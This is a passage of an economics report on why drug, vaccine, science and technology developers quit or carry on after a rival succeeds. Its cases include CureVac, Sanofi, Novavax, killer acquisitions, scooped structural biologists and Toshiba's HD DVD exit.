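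Some of the vaccines that failed on scientific grounds did so partly by comparison with rivals. Merck (2021) stopped developing both of its vaccines on 25 January 2021, after Phase I, to concentrate on two COVID-19 treatments. IAVI (2021), its nonprofit partner on one of them, V590, called the immune response "inferior to those seen following natural infection" and to those reported for other vaccines. The comparison with infection alone would probably have been enough to end the project. Altimmune dropped its nasal spray vaccine in June 2021 because it produced fewer antibodies than authorised vaccines. If no other vaccine had existed, the same data might have justified another trial.

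### CureVac's late and weak vaccine

The German company CureVac's mRNA vaccine seemed close to market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing it on 12 February 2021 (EMA, *CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine (CVnCoV)*). But the vaccine prevented only 48% of cases in its main trial (Meyer 2021, *CureVac scraps its first-generation COVID-19 vaccine candidate, shares tumble*), and CureVac withdrew the vaccine on 11 October.

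CureVac gave timing as a reason. It did not expect its first vaccine to be approved before the second quarter of 2022, and it hoped to have a second one, developed with the British company GSK, in late-stage trials by then. In animals, the second vaccine had produced up to ten times the immune response of the first. CureVac's chief executive said "the requirements to effectively address the virus and emerging variants have changed".

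The leading vaccines' results made an efficacy of 48% look worse. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports that the planners of the main American trials had allowed for an efficacy of only 50% to 60%. By February 2021, the first few placebo trials had shown 62% to 95%, according to *COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Fleming, Krause and colleagues, 2021). A year earlier, governments might have welcomed a vaccine that prevented half of all cases.

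CureVac's vaccine didn't work, even though mRNA technology did. One possible reason is that CureVac used chemically unmodified mRNA, whereas Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna modified theirs. CureVac and GSK began developing modified mRNA as well.

### Sanofi and Imperial College

The French company Sanofi came closer to quitting purely because its rivals had succeeded. On 28 September 2021, Sanofi (2021) announced good early results for MRT5500, its mRNA vaccine. Depending on the dose, 91% to 100% of volunteers had developed neutralising antibodies. The same day, Sanofi said it would not begin Phase III, "given sufficient mRNA COVID-19 vaccines supply can be expected going forward". According to the trade publication GEN, Thomas Triomphe, the head of Sanofi's vaccines business, said a launch in late 2022 or early 2023 would have been "late and with no differentiation".

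Doubts about the science may also have contributed to Sanofi's decision to stop developing MRT5500. The early results showed antibody responses rather than protection from disease, and the vaccine used unmodified mRNA, as CureVac's disappointing vaccine had. But Sanofi cited neither problem. Like Johnson & Johnson's hepatitis C treatment, MRT5500 could have had an excellent chance of success and still not been worth finishing if little of the market was left.

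Sanofi remained interested in mRNA. Two weeks earlier it had completed its $3.2 billion purchase of Translate Bio, the company behind MRT5500, and it had promised about €400 million a year for a new mRNA research centre. It now turned to influenza and planned to use modified mRNA. The leaders' success had therefore put Sanofi off a project in the same market, but it kept investing in the same technology for other diseases. Both responses fit Krieger's model, although Sanofi had been working with Translate Bio since 2018, before the leaders' success.

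Sanofi also kept a second COVID-19 vaccine, developed with GSK, which contains a protein from the virus instead of instructions for making it. If learning from the winners' success had mattered most, Sanofi should have favoured the vaccine that shared their technology. But the protein vaccine offered doctors something different, and it had been in a Phase III trial of 35,000 people since May, with American government support, so Sanofi needed to spend less to finish it.

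Early in 2021, before it had the results of its first trial, Imperial College London shifted its COVID-19 vaccine work to mutations and booster doses. Its vaccine used self-amplifying RNA, which copies itself inside cells and so works at very low doses. Robin Shattock, who led the project, said it was "not the right time to start a new efficacy trial" in Britain (Scheuber, *Imperial vaccine tech to target COVID mutations and booster doses*). The Medical Research Council, which had helped pay for the work, said Imperial made the change because several vaccines already had approval.

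The review of 40 candidates instead attributes Imperial's decision to a weak immune response. Wighton reports in *Self-amplifying RNA COVID-19 vaccine technology safe in humans, suggests study* that the trial later found a response in up to 87% of participants. That was lower than in Sanofi's trial, but Imperial made its decision before the results were in. Its team kept working on boosters and new variants and considered a Phase III trial abroad, so Imperial redirected the technology rather than abandoning it. A university that wants its work to be useful may also react differently to a rival's success than a company that needs sales.

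### How the first vaccines changed later trials

The first vaccines won approval through trials that compared them with a placebo. Once people could get a working vaccine, many no longer wanted to risk being in the placebo group. From mid-December 2020, volunteers in several trials in the United States could ask which injection they had received. In AstraZeneca's American trial, 90.8% of the 32,450 participants eventually found out, and most got a vaccine from outside the study, according to *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)*.

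The American company Novavax was in a worse position because its US trial began enrolling just after the first authorisations. It let volunteers leave the blinded part of the study if they wanted an authorised vaccine. From April 2021 it used a crossover design, in which the placebo group receives the vaccine and the vaccine group receives a placebo. Everyone gets protection without needing to know the order, but the researchers lose their unvaccinated comparison group.

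Testing a new vaccine against an approved one avoids the ethical problem but can require a huge trial. Suppose 1% of unvaccinated people would fall ill during a study of 30,000 volunteers. With half on placebo and half on a vaccine that is 60% effective, the researchers would see 150 + 60 = 210 cases. If both groups received vaccines that were 90% effective, they would see only 30. They would need 150,000 volunteers to reach the roughly 150 cases that each of the main American trials required.

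Immunobridging lets researchers compare antibody levels instead of counting cases. If a new vaccine produces at least as strong an antibody response as a vaccine already known to work, a regulator may accept that as evidence of protection. *Immunobridging Trials* gives the example of updated vaccines against the Omicron variant, which needed trials of only 819 people. The original Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech trials had enrolled 30,420 and 43,548 people. If immunobridging reduced the remaining cost in the running example from $150 million to $50 million, a company with a 50% chance of success would break even on a prize of $100 million instead of $300 million.

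The leaders could obstruct comparative trials because they made the vaccines that followers needed as comparators. Their contracts with governments often reserved the doses for public vaccination. Melanie Saville, of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, warned in *Comparator vaccines are needed if vital COVID-19 R&D is to progress* that the shortage was "already stalling the development of promising vaccine candidates". Her colleague Nicole Lurie said that sellers had no motive to help a competitor, according to the Inquirer's *Vaccine makers should supply shots for trials to spur development* (2021). AstraZeneca was an exception, and its vaccine was the comparator in planned or running trials by four followers, including France's Valneva and South Korea's SK Bioscience.

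Some placebo trials still went ahead. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* reports one that enrolled 31,038 participants between December 2021 and May 2022 to test a nasal-spray vaccine. More than half had already received another vaccine, so the trial partly tested whether the spray gave extra protection.

### Public money and advance purchase contracts

Governments wanted the other developers to continue after the first one succeeded. They needed more doses than any one company could make, and they didn't know in advance which vaccines would work. Britain signed agreements for at least seven candidates. The American programme Operation Warp Speed spent billions of dollars and supported five Phase III trials, run by Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi. It deliberately chose different technologies, and companies could prepare for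 mass production during their trials.

This support could keep a firm in a race it would otherwise leave. In the running example, if the chance of success stays at 20% and the prize falls to $400 million, the company loses $70 million on average by continuing. If a government pays $100 million of the remaining $150 million cost, the company gains $30 million on average by continuing (0.20 × $400 million − $50 million).

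An advance purchase contract, in which a government orders doses before regulators have approved the vaccine, can protect a developer's sales even if a rival finishes first, but the protection has limits. CureVac's contract with the European Commission covered 225 million doses, according to Agence Europe's *CureVac withdraws its first Covid-19 vaccine*. CHEManager's *CureVac Pulls CVnCov from EMA Approval Process* (2021) gives 405 million, which probably includes an option to buy more. The order was for CureVac's first vaccine and was meant to meet immediate pandemic need, so it lapsed when the company withdrew that vaccine. CureVac could only try to transfer the commitment to its second vaccine.

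### The developers that carried on

Many followers did reach the market. By 13 May 2022, 38 vaccines had been authorised in at least one country, according to *Variants of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) and Vaccine Effectiveness*. The table covers some of the main ones. A WHO emergency listing helps United Nations agencies and countries without a large regulator to buy a vaccine.

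| Developer | Approval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm and Sinovac (China) | WHO listing, May and June 2021 | WHO extended Sinovac's listing to children in 2022 |
| Bharat Biotech (India) | WHO listing, November 2021 | Supply later suspended |
| Novavax (US) | EU, December 2021; US emergency use, July 2022; full US licence, May 2025 | Sanofi took over the US and EU authorisations in 2025 |
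| Valneva (France) | EU, June 2022 | Withdrawn |
| Sanofi and GSK (France and UK) | EU, November 2022 | Withdrawn |

Sinovac in China and Bharat Biotech in India both had Phase III trials under way by the end of 2020. Cuba authorised two vaccines of its own, Abdala and Soberana 02, in the summer of 2021. In Abdala's Phase II trial, 89% of the volunteers who received the chosen dose developed antibodies against the virus.

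Developers that finished early did not always stay in the market. The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines within months of the first vaccine, but both companies later asked to withdraw them, as *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* notes. The Spanish company HIPRA won European approval as late as March 2023.

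Novavax is the best-documented survivor. *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccine Update* (Colpitts, 2026), a Sanofi presentation to the FDA's advisers, lists Novavax's protein vaccine as the only alternative to mRNA with an American licence in 2026. In May 2024 Novavax agreed to market the vaccine jointly with Sanofi, which had by then given up both of its own. Full American approval the next year triggered a $175 million payment from Sanofi, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Approves BLA for Novavax's COVID-19 Vaccine* (2025).

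The FDA's licence for Novavax's vaccine covers only people aged 65 and over and those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that puts them at high risk. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Novavax Receives Full Licensure From FDA* (2025) reported that the FDA also asked for a new placebo-controlled trial. Novavax agreed to run it in people aged 50 to 64, so it faced the cost of another large trial more than four years after the first authorisations.

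Novavax's revenue rose from $682 million in 2024 to $1,123 million in 2025, but $667 million of the 2025 total came in the first quarter. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68.3 million, according to *Novavax (NASDAQ:NVAX) Announces Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.16 EPS* (Jones, 2026). Moderna (2026) reported $1.3 billion for the same quarter, about 19 times as much. The comparison is rough because Moderna has other products and much of Novavax's income now comes from partners.

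New variants of the virus have kept the market open because people need updated vaccines. Unlike a hepatitis C cure, a single course does not permanently remove a customer. In August 2026, Novavax announced that American, European and Japanese regulators had approved a version for the XFG variant (Novavax, 2026). Sanofi has also begun a Phase III trial of the vaccine combined with one for influenza, which earned Novavax another $125 million, according to EconoTimes' *Novavax Reports $125 Million Milestone After Sanofi Trial Dosing* (2026).

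Variants also helped the leaders, because a company with an approved vaccine can update it after a small antibody study, while a newcomer must first show that its vaccine works. Demand has also shrunk. Colpitts put COVID-19 vaccination among Americans aged 65 and over at 22% in the 2025–26 season, down from 29% a year earlier and less than half the rate for influenza.

### How far the episode generalises

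Because vaccine developers received public money, the vaccine race is a poor guide to how often followers persist when they fund their own research. Governments may also have wanted a domestic vaccine regardless of profit, which would help explain why Cuba and Kazakhstan developed their own.

The exits are more useful evidence, especially Sanofi's. Its managers stopped even though they had money, good early data and a technology that others had just proved. By then, nine months after the first authorisations, mRNA vaccines were easy to get in rich countries. Triomphe said there was no need for another one "when you can walk down the street to any pharmacy and get one". But that same month, CEPI was warning that doses were still scarce worldwide and that trial sponsors could not buy them on the open market. Unmet need was therefore not enough to keep Sanofi's project going.

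In an ordinary drug market, the first company to win approval can often supply most paying customers soon afterwards, so a follower may have less time to enter the market than the COVID-19 vaccine developers had. A follower is also less likely to lose trial volunteers to the approved drug within weeks, because few drugs reach as many people as quickly as the vaccines did.

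## How money and other projects affect the decision to continue

When Sanofi dropped its mRNA COVID-19 vaccine, it could use the same technology for an influenza vaccine. A company with only one drug has no such alternative, so it may continue a project that a larger company would drop.

Suppose two companies each have a drug with a 50% chance of success that would cost another $150 million to develop, and a rival's approval has cut the payoff from success to $340 million. For both, continuing is worth 0.50 × $340 million − $150 million = $20 million. One company has no other drug and would close if it stopped, so it continues. The other is a large company with the money and staff for only one more trial, and its best alternative project is worth $60 million. It drops the drug for that project, which is worth $40 million more.

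That $60 million is the drug's opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resources. It raises the large company's break-even prize from $300 million to (150 + 60) / 0.50 = $420 million. If a rival's success leaves a prize between those two figures, the large company should quit and the small one should continue, even if they agree about the science and the market. The difference disappears if the large company can afford to run both trials.

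Large companies drop many drugs to rationalise their portfolios. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites a study of four large companies between 2000 and 2010, which found that 21% of drugs in Phases I and II ended for this reason and only 7% for commercial reasons.

### What managers lose when a project ends

If a one-drug firm closes, its managers, unlike its shareholders, lose their jobs, and much of what they know may be useless elsewhere. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) add this loss to the decision whether to begin Phase II. Shareholders do best if the firm continues only when pX − I ≥ A, where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the firm could get for the drug by stopping. The managers want to continue when pX − I + b ≥ A, where b is their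 private benefit from keeping the project alive.

If the prize in the example falls to $260 million, continuing loses $20 million on average. Managers who think keeping the project is worth $30 million to them would still continue if they could fund it. With $10 million in the bank, they need $140 million from investors, who would refuse because the project will earn only $130 million on average. With $50 million in the bank, they need only $100 million, and new investors can expect to get their money back. The existing shareholders bear the loss, since stopping would have left them with $50 million and continuing leaves them with $30 million on average.

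Guedj and Scharfstein tested this reasoning on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They classified a firm as early-stage if its annual revenue was $30 million or less, and split those firms by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

| | Established firms | Early-stage firms with less cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
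| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Together, the early-stage firms moved 61% of their drugs into Phase II but only 14% of those into Phase III. Their Phase II results were also worse, with tumours shrinking in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% for the established firms.

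Continuing was expensive for the cash-rich small firms. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $23.5 million for a Phase II trial at large companies. At that price, the cash-rich small firms would have spent about $730 million on Phase II trials for each drug that reached Phase III, compared with $94 million for the other small firms and $67 million for the established ones. The $730 million figure is very rough because it rests on a single successful drug.

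### Are the managers to blame?

Small firms' drugs did worse in Phase II than established firms' drugs, which counts against the idea that small firms push more drugs forward because they know more about them than outsiders do. Guedj and Scharfstein also found no sign that small firms accept worse odds because they are aiming for bigger rewards. The small firms' drugs were about as novel as the others, and allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The few that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for established firms' drugs, although established firms also have larger sales forces.

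Inexperience could explain some of the poor trial results, but it does not readily explain why small firms with more cash did so much worse than those with less. Over-optimism could explain as much as self-interest, and Guedj and Scharfstein point out that b could equally measure how much managers overestimate their drug.

Opportunity cost is a more serious alternative explanation, because it predicts much the same pattern even if no one acts against the shareholders' interests. The small company in the opening example is right to keep a drug that the large one is right to drop, and on average such drugs will fail more often. The cash-rich firms are harder to defend in this way, because so few of their drugs went on to Phase III.

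Reluctance to stop is at most part of the explanation. The cash-rich small firms probably also had weaker drugs to begin with. A firm that advances its weak drugs along with its good ones should still get the good ones to Phase III, but only 2% of these firms' Phase I drugs got that far within the time limits, compared with 16% of the established firms' drugs.

Guedj and Scharfstein did not study news about rivals. If they are right about managers, a one-drug firm with plenty of cash should be among the followers least likely to quit after a rival's success. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found that highly exposed companies slowed down most in crowded markets, but this may not contradict the prediction, because many of those companies had other projects to move to.

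Managers at large companies can also have reasons to advance weak drugs. Da Rin and colleagues found that the share of drug companies in their sample that tied managers' pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. A common goal is the number of drugs that move to the next phase of trials. They also found that drugs licensed from other firms succeeded more often than drugs the companies had developed internally, even after allowing for differences in phase and type of disease.

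In Phase II, most of this gap came from companies that paid managers for progress. Da Rin and colleagues argue that research teams at this stage know more than their superiors about a drug's weaknesses, and that nobody blames them for a failure because most drugs fail in Phase II. In Phases I and III, where teams have less private knowledge, the same kind of pay did not harm internal drugs and sometimes helped them.

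Companies also seem to choose good drugs to license. Industry analysts had rated the in-licensed drugs as more likely to win approval than similar internal ones, and expected them to sell more. But *A breath of fresh air* (2009) cites one earlier study in which licensed drugs did better than internal ones and two in which they did worse.

Contracts also affect the decision, because a company can't easily cancel a licensed project for reasons unrelated to the drug. Da Rin and colleagues found evidence that this restriction keeps some licensed drugs in development, although they still found an effect of managers' pay after excluding projects that had ended for non-technical reasons. A company may therefore continue a licensed drug after a rival's success that would have led it to cancel an internal project.

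### When the money runs out

A company may have to abandon a project it would like to continue. In 2009 the biotechnology company Marshall Edwards stopped developing the cancer drug phenoxodiol because it thought raising the money to finish the trial was "most unlikely". *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* (Mace, 2023) reports this case and shows that it was not unusual.

Mace followed 576 drugs whose publicly traded developers announced a Phase I trial between 2008 and 2015, and recorded whether the American stock market rose or fell over the next 60 days. If the market fell, a drug's chance of moving on to Phase II was lower by 40% of the average rate. A general fall in share prices is not evidence about any particular drug. The drugs that survived a downturn were no more likely than others to reach the later stages of testing, so developers were not simply dropping the weaker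 ones. Mace found no such effect among privately owned companies.

A rival's success could lead companies that are behind to abandon their projects if it makes investors less willing to fund them. A follower with enough cash to finish its trials can ignore a fall in its share price, but one that must raise money for Phase III may have to stop, even if it has become more optimistic about its drug. Cash also seems to affect who wins. *Cash breeds success*, a study of American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, found that an established company was more likely to win a patent race the more cash it had and the less its challenger had.

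### When a company's existing products lose sales

Competition can reduce a company's income from drugs it already sells, as well as its future sales. The company then has less money for research but a greater need for new products. Thakor and Lo (2020), in *Competition and R&D Financing*, studied the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a US law that let generic drug makers skip most of the testing done on the original drug. They compared 336 drug and biotechnology companies with 99 similar companies in other research-heavy industries between 1977 and 1991.

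After the law, the drug companies' research spending as a share of total assets rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 19%, relative to the comparison group. Their cash holdings rose by roughly 7.6%, and their net debt (debt minus cash) fell by roughly 11.6%. They produced fewer patents, but the stock market valued each one more highly.

In Thakor and Lo's model, companies hold more cash because investors may refuse to fund a second stage of research if the first-stage results are only fairly good. A cash reserve lets a company continue without that funding. This protects a sound project from the kind of downturn Mace studied, but it also lets managers continue a bad one, as the cash-rich firms in the cancer study may have done.

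Greater competition from generic drugs differs from a rival's success in a research race because it makes old products less profitable, and so makes new ones more attractive by comparison. Thakor and Lo assume that a patent fully protects a successful new drug from competitors, which rules out the discouragement effect. The 1984 law also gave new drugs a longer period of exclusive sales, which may have encouraged research on its own.

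*Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) studied a more sudden loss, an FDA safety warning about a company's approved drug, often prompted by newly discovered side effects. Over the next three years, the affected companies' research spending as a share of assets rose by 21% relative to other drug companies. Their chance of buying a drug project from outside, normally 11%, rose by 8 percentage points. They mostly bought drugs in the same field of medicine as the damaged product, and companies with few promising drugs of their own bought the most. The affected companies did not start noticeably more projects internally.

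Other companies that were developing drugs in the same field, but had none on the market, started fewer projects and shut down more, even though a competitor's product had just been damaged. Krieger and colleagues attribute the difference to the sales staff and relationships with doctors that the company with the damaged drug already had and could use for a replacement. If a sales force costs $100 million and a drug has a 50% chance of approval, the project is worth $50 million more to a company that already has the sales force. The warning may also have made doctors and patients wary of any new drug in the field, which would discourage companies without that advantage.

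### Selling the project to a competitor

A follower that can't afford to continue, or doesn't want to, may be able to sell its project or the whole company. The buyer often has money and experience that the seller lacks. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) found that drugs were more likely to reach the market if another company had acquired their original developer. Small firms' drugs also did better when the buyer was large than when it was another small firm. The researchers, who work for the economic consultancy Cornerstone Research, describe their result as an association. Buyers presumably look for promising drugs, so the acquisition may not have caused the success.

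Some companies buy a drug project to keep the drug off the market. In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly through Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, argued that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses the case to introduce the term in its title, which means buying a potential competitor's project in order to end it.

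The small company in the opening example has a project worth $20 million. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of success, and success would cost the rival with the first drug $200 million in lost profit. The rival would face an average loss of $100 million, so it could buy the project for $60 million, close it and be $40 million better off on average. It would have little reason to finish the new drug, because many of that drug's sales would replace sales of its own.

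Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project with the same mechanism in the same therapeutic class. Projects in overlapping acquisitions were 23.4% less likely to show further development than those in non-overlapping acquisitions. Before the deals, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate. From this difference, the researchers estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of acquisitions in their sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions.

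The estimate depends on ruling out innocent reasons for closing a project. The result also held when the acquired company had just one drug, which suggests that buyers were not simply keeping the best of several. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and the acquired molecules did not lead to similar new drugs, so it is less likely that buyers wanted the seller's scientists or technology. Buyers also do not seem to have been picking up failing companies cheaply, because overlapping deals did not have lower valuations on average.

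A buyer with a similar drug may still be better than other buyers at spotting a hidden weakness in a project, and may end it for that reason. No test based on the seller's earlier progress can fully exclude this possibility. But it doesn't explain why the closures were concentrated in markets with little competition, or where the buyer's own patent had years left to run. Deals involving overlapping drugs also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the competition authorities, and the projects in those deals were especially likely to end.

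The findings of Cunningham and colleagues are compatible with those of Al-Chanati and colleagues. Acquired drugs can still do better than average if about 6% of buyers close a project to protect their own sales and most of the others help theirs advance. The projects most at risk of being closed share both a market and a technology with the buyer's drug. A rival's success also raises the chances of these projects the most, so the company that finished first may pay to end a project that its own success had made more promising.

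A ban on killer acquisitions would not necessarily keep more followers in the race. Cunningham and colleagues note that the hope of being bought may encourage people to start drug projects, so they leave open whether these deals harm society overall.

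## Scooped scientists and the losers of standards wars

When a drug company quits after a rival's success, it is hard to tell how much the smaller market, the remaining costs and doubts about the science each contributed. Two kinds of race outside medicine make these causes easier to separate. Scientists who study proteins often learn that they have lost when their work is almost finished, so finishing it takes little more work. In a contest between technical standards, both products usually work already, so the loser already knows that its technology is feasible.

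### The priority rule

Scientists usually can't sell a basic discovery, so they compete for credit. Under a convention called the priority rule, most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Scientists say they have been "scooped" when a competitor publishes the same result before them.

Economists have often assumed that the winner of a scientific race gets all the credit. In 1994 Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested that this is because the team that publishes second can't prove it would have found the answer without reading the first team's paper. If second place were worth nothing, a scooped team should stop at once, however little work it had left.

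Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what second place is worth in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams working on the same protein are trying to find the same shape, and most use the same method, X-ray crystallography, so their projects are nearly identical.

### Finding races that the scientists did not know about

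Scooped projects are hard to study because many are never published. But structural biologists must upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper is published, or for a year if none is, and records the upload and release dates.

A team that uploads its structure before another team's version becomes public must have finished without seeing the other's answer. Hill and Stein count this as a race, and the team whose structure is released first as the winner. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

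In one race to solve a structure, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure became public in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. Irvine published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden published in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

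Better teams might win more often, and they would attract more citations even if they lost. Hill and Stein found a small bias of this kind. The winners' past work and universities predicted about 6% more citations than the losers', regardless of who published first. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimated effect of losing.

### What second place is worth

| Outcome | Winning projects | Scooped projects |
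|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 85% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% |
| Among the most cited 10% of papers | 15% | 11% |
| Citations in the first five years | 29 | 23 |

The scooped paper gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of this citation penalty comes from having to publish in a less prominent journal. Between papers in the same journal, the gap is only about 4%. A few scooped papers appear in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival's structure became public.

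Journal editors therefore have much control over what a scooped team can still gain. In 2018 *PLoS Biology* announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study.

The loser's share of citations also depends on how late it publishes and how well known the two laboratories are. Papers released within a month of the winner's received about as many citations, while those around eight months behind received only half as many. Some of that gap may arise because teams with weaker results take longer to publish. Well-known laboratories that beat lesser-known ones received 65% of the two papers' combined citations, while lesser-known laboratories that beat well-known ones received only 46%, less than the losers did.

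Losing raised the share of projects that went unpublished from about 12% to 15%. This is a small response, but these teams had already solved their structures and had little left to do except publish. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a team that finishes first and 79 to one that finishes second, in line with the difference in citations. A team sure of finishing should stop because it lost only if the remaining work would take effort worth between 79 and 100, since above 100 it should have stopped already. Few teams with a finished structure can have that much left to do, so we can learn little from these figures about how scientists react when most of the work is still ahead.

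### What scientists expect

Scientists overestimate how likely they are to lose a race and how much losing harms them. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then to imagine that a competitor had published the same result in *Science*. The last column below covers the real races most like this scenario, in which a team lost soon after uploading its structure and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

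| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those most worried about competitors may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of papers that overlapped with theirs less closely than the papers in the study did. Even so, just 6% said they would abandon their paper if scooped. Respondents were willing to finish a project that would get less than half the winner's citations, presumably because so little work remained.

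The same pessimism could do more harm earlier in a project. A team that expects to lose 59% of the project's value would stop if the remaining work cost more than 41% of the original value. If it would really lose only 21%, it would be wrong to stop when the remaining work cost between 41% and 79%.

### What scooped scientists do next

Some teams learned they had lost after collecting their X-ray data but before uploading a structure, when they could still change the project. In theory they could hurry to limit the penalty, broaden the work to make it more valuable, or quit. Those that continued mostly broadened the work. They released it an average of 2.1 years after the winner, compared with about four months for teams that had already uploaded their structures.

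These teams were more likely to include several structures in one paper, and their papers' titles referred less often to a protein's structure and more often to its function or mechanism. They were also about 8 percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that uses a known structure to work out a similar new one. The winner's published structure may have made their work easier. They gained know-how from losing, even though nobody had doubted the problem could be solved.

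Papers by teams that lost earlier received 28% fewer citations than the winners' papers, a larger gap than for teams that lost later. But this sample leaves out every team that gave up before uploading anything, so it can't show what share of scooped teams quit.

Losing also has a modest effect on whether scientists stay in the field. The next table shows the share of scientists who published again within five years, not counting the paper from the race. Novices are those who first published no more than seven years before the race.

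| | Winners | Scooped scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Novices: any biomedical paper | 47% | 41% |
| Novices: another paper on a molecule's structure | 36% | 32% |
| Veterans: any biomedical paper | 99% | 98% |
| Veterans: another paper on a molecule's structure | 84% | 80% |

Nearly all the veterans kept publishing, so those who left structural biology seem to have moved to other research. Some novices stopped publishing altogether. They may have been scooped while looking for a permanent job, although many young researchers leave science anyway. Scooped scientists did not publish significantly fewer papers overall, but their later work received about 20% fewer citations. Hill and Stein did not track whether scooped scientists kept studying the same protein, so anyone who dropped the protein but remained in the field would count as having stayed.

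### Network effects and tipping

A scooped paper is still useful to other scientists, who can cite both papers, but a losing technical standard can become less useful even if nothing about it changes. This can happen when a product has a network effect, meaning that its value to each user depends on how many other people use it. For example, a video recorder is useless without cassettes that fit it, and film companies release more titles for the format that more people own.

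Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, describe how a lead in a standards war can reinforce itself. Buyers prefer the format they expect others to choose, and each purchase makes that format more attractive to the next buyer. A market tips when this process moves it almost entirely to one standard, which need not be the better product.

Suppose two formats are equally good and each player costs $120 to make. Buyers will pay $1 more for a player in the leading format for every percentage point by which its market share exceeds the other's. The leader charges $150. If it has 60% of the market and its rival has 40%, the rival must charge $130 to compete and makes $10 on each player. If the leader's share grows to 80%, the rival must charge $90 and loses $30 on each player, even though its players work as well as before.

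### Toshiba's withdrawal from HD DVD

In the mid-2000s, two incompatible disc formats competed to replace the DVD for high-definition films. Toshiba led the companies behind HD DVD, and Sony led those behind Blu-ray. HD DVD's backers promoted it as cheaper, while a Blu-ray disc could hold more. The outcome still looked open in August 2007, when the film studios Paramount and DreamWorks Animation dropped Blu-ray for HD DVD, as ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc* recounts.

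On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros. announced that it would stop releasing films on HD DVD and use only Blu-ray. The studio was Hollywood's biggest seller of DVDs, with 18% to 20% of American sales, according to Reuters' *Warner Bros. to Back Blu-ray DVD Format Exclusively* (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *DVD format war appears to be over* reported that the decision left HD DVD with two of the six major studios. Warner Bros. (2008) said it was responding to what consumers wanted.

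Toshiba did not quit immediately. Two days later, the head of its American consumer business said the company still believed HD DVD was the best format for consumers. On 14 January Toshiba cut its prices, bringing one player down to $150. But the studios' choices were leading shops and rental companies to drop the format. Netflix and Best Buy said on 11 February that they would phase out HD DVD, and Wal-Mart followed on 15 February.

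Toshiba announced its exit on 19 February, 46 days after Warner's decision. Its president, Atsutoshi Nishida, said Warner's move had left the company with "no chance to win", according to AP's *HD-DVD done, Blu-ray wins* (2008). Analysts had expected Toshiba to phase the format out quietly to protect its pride, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in a blog post from Microsoft (2008).

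In the same interview, Nishida estimated that without Warner, HD DVD would have kept only 20% to 30% of the film market (High-Def Digest, 2008). A drug that reaches the market after a rival can make good money with a share that size. But HD DVD's share would probably have kept falling, because each studio or shop it lost gave buyers another reason to choose Blu-ray.

The business was also losing a lot of money. According to StorageNewsletter, Toshiba cut its HD DVD sales forecast for the financial year ending in March 2008 from ¥65 billion to ¥26 billion and raised the expected operating loss from ¥50 billion to ¥65 billion. DV Hardware reported an eventual loss of ¥108.5 billion, which probably includes the cost of closing the business.

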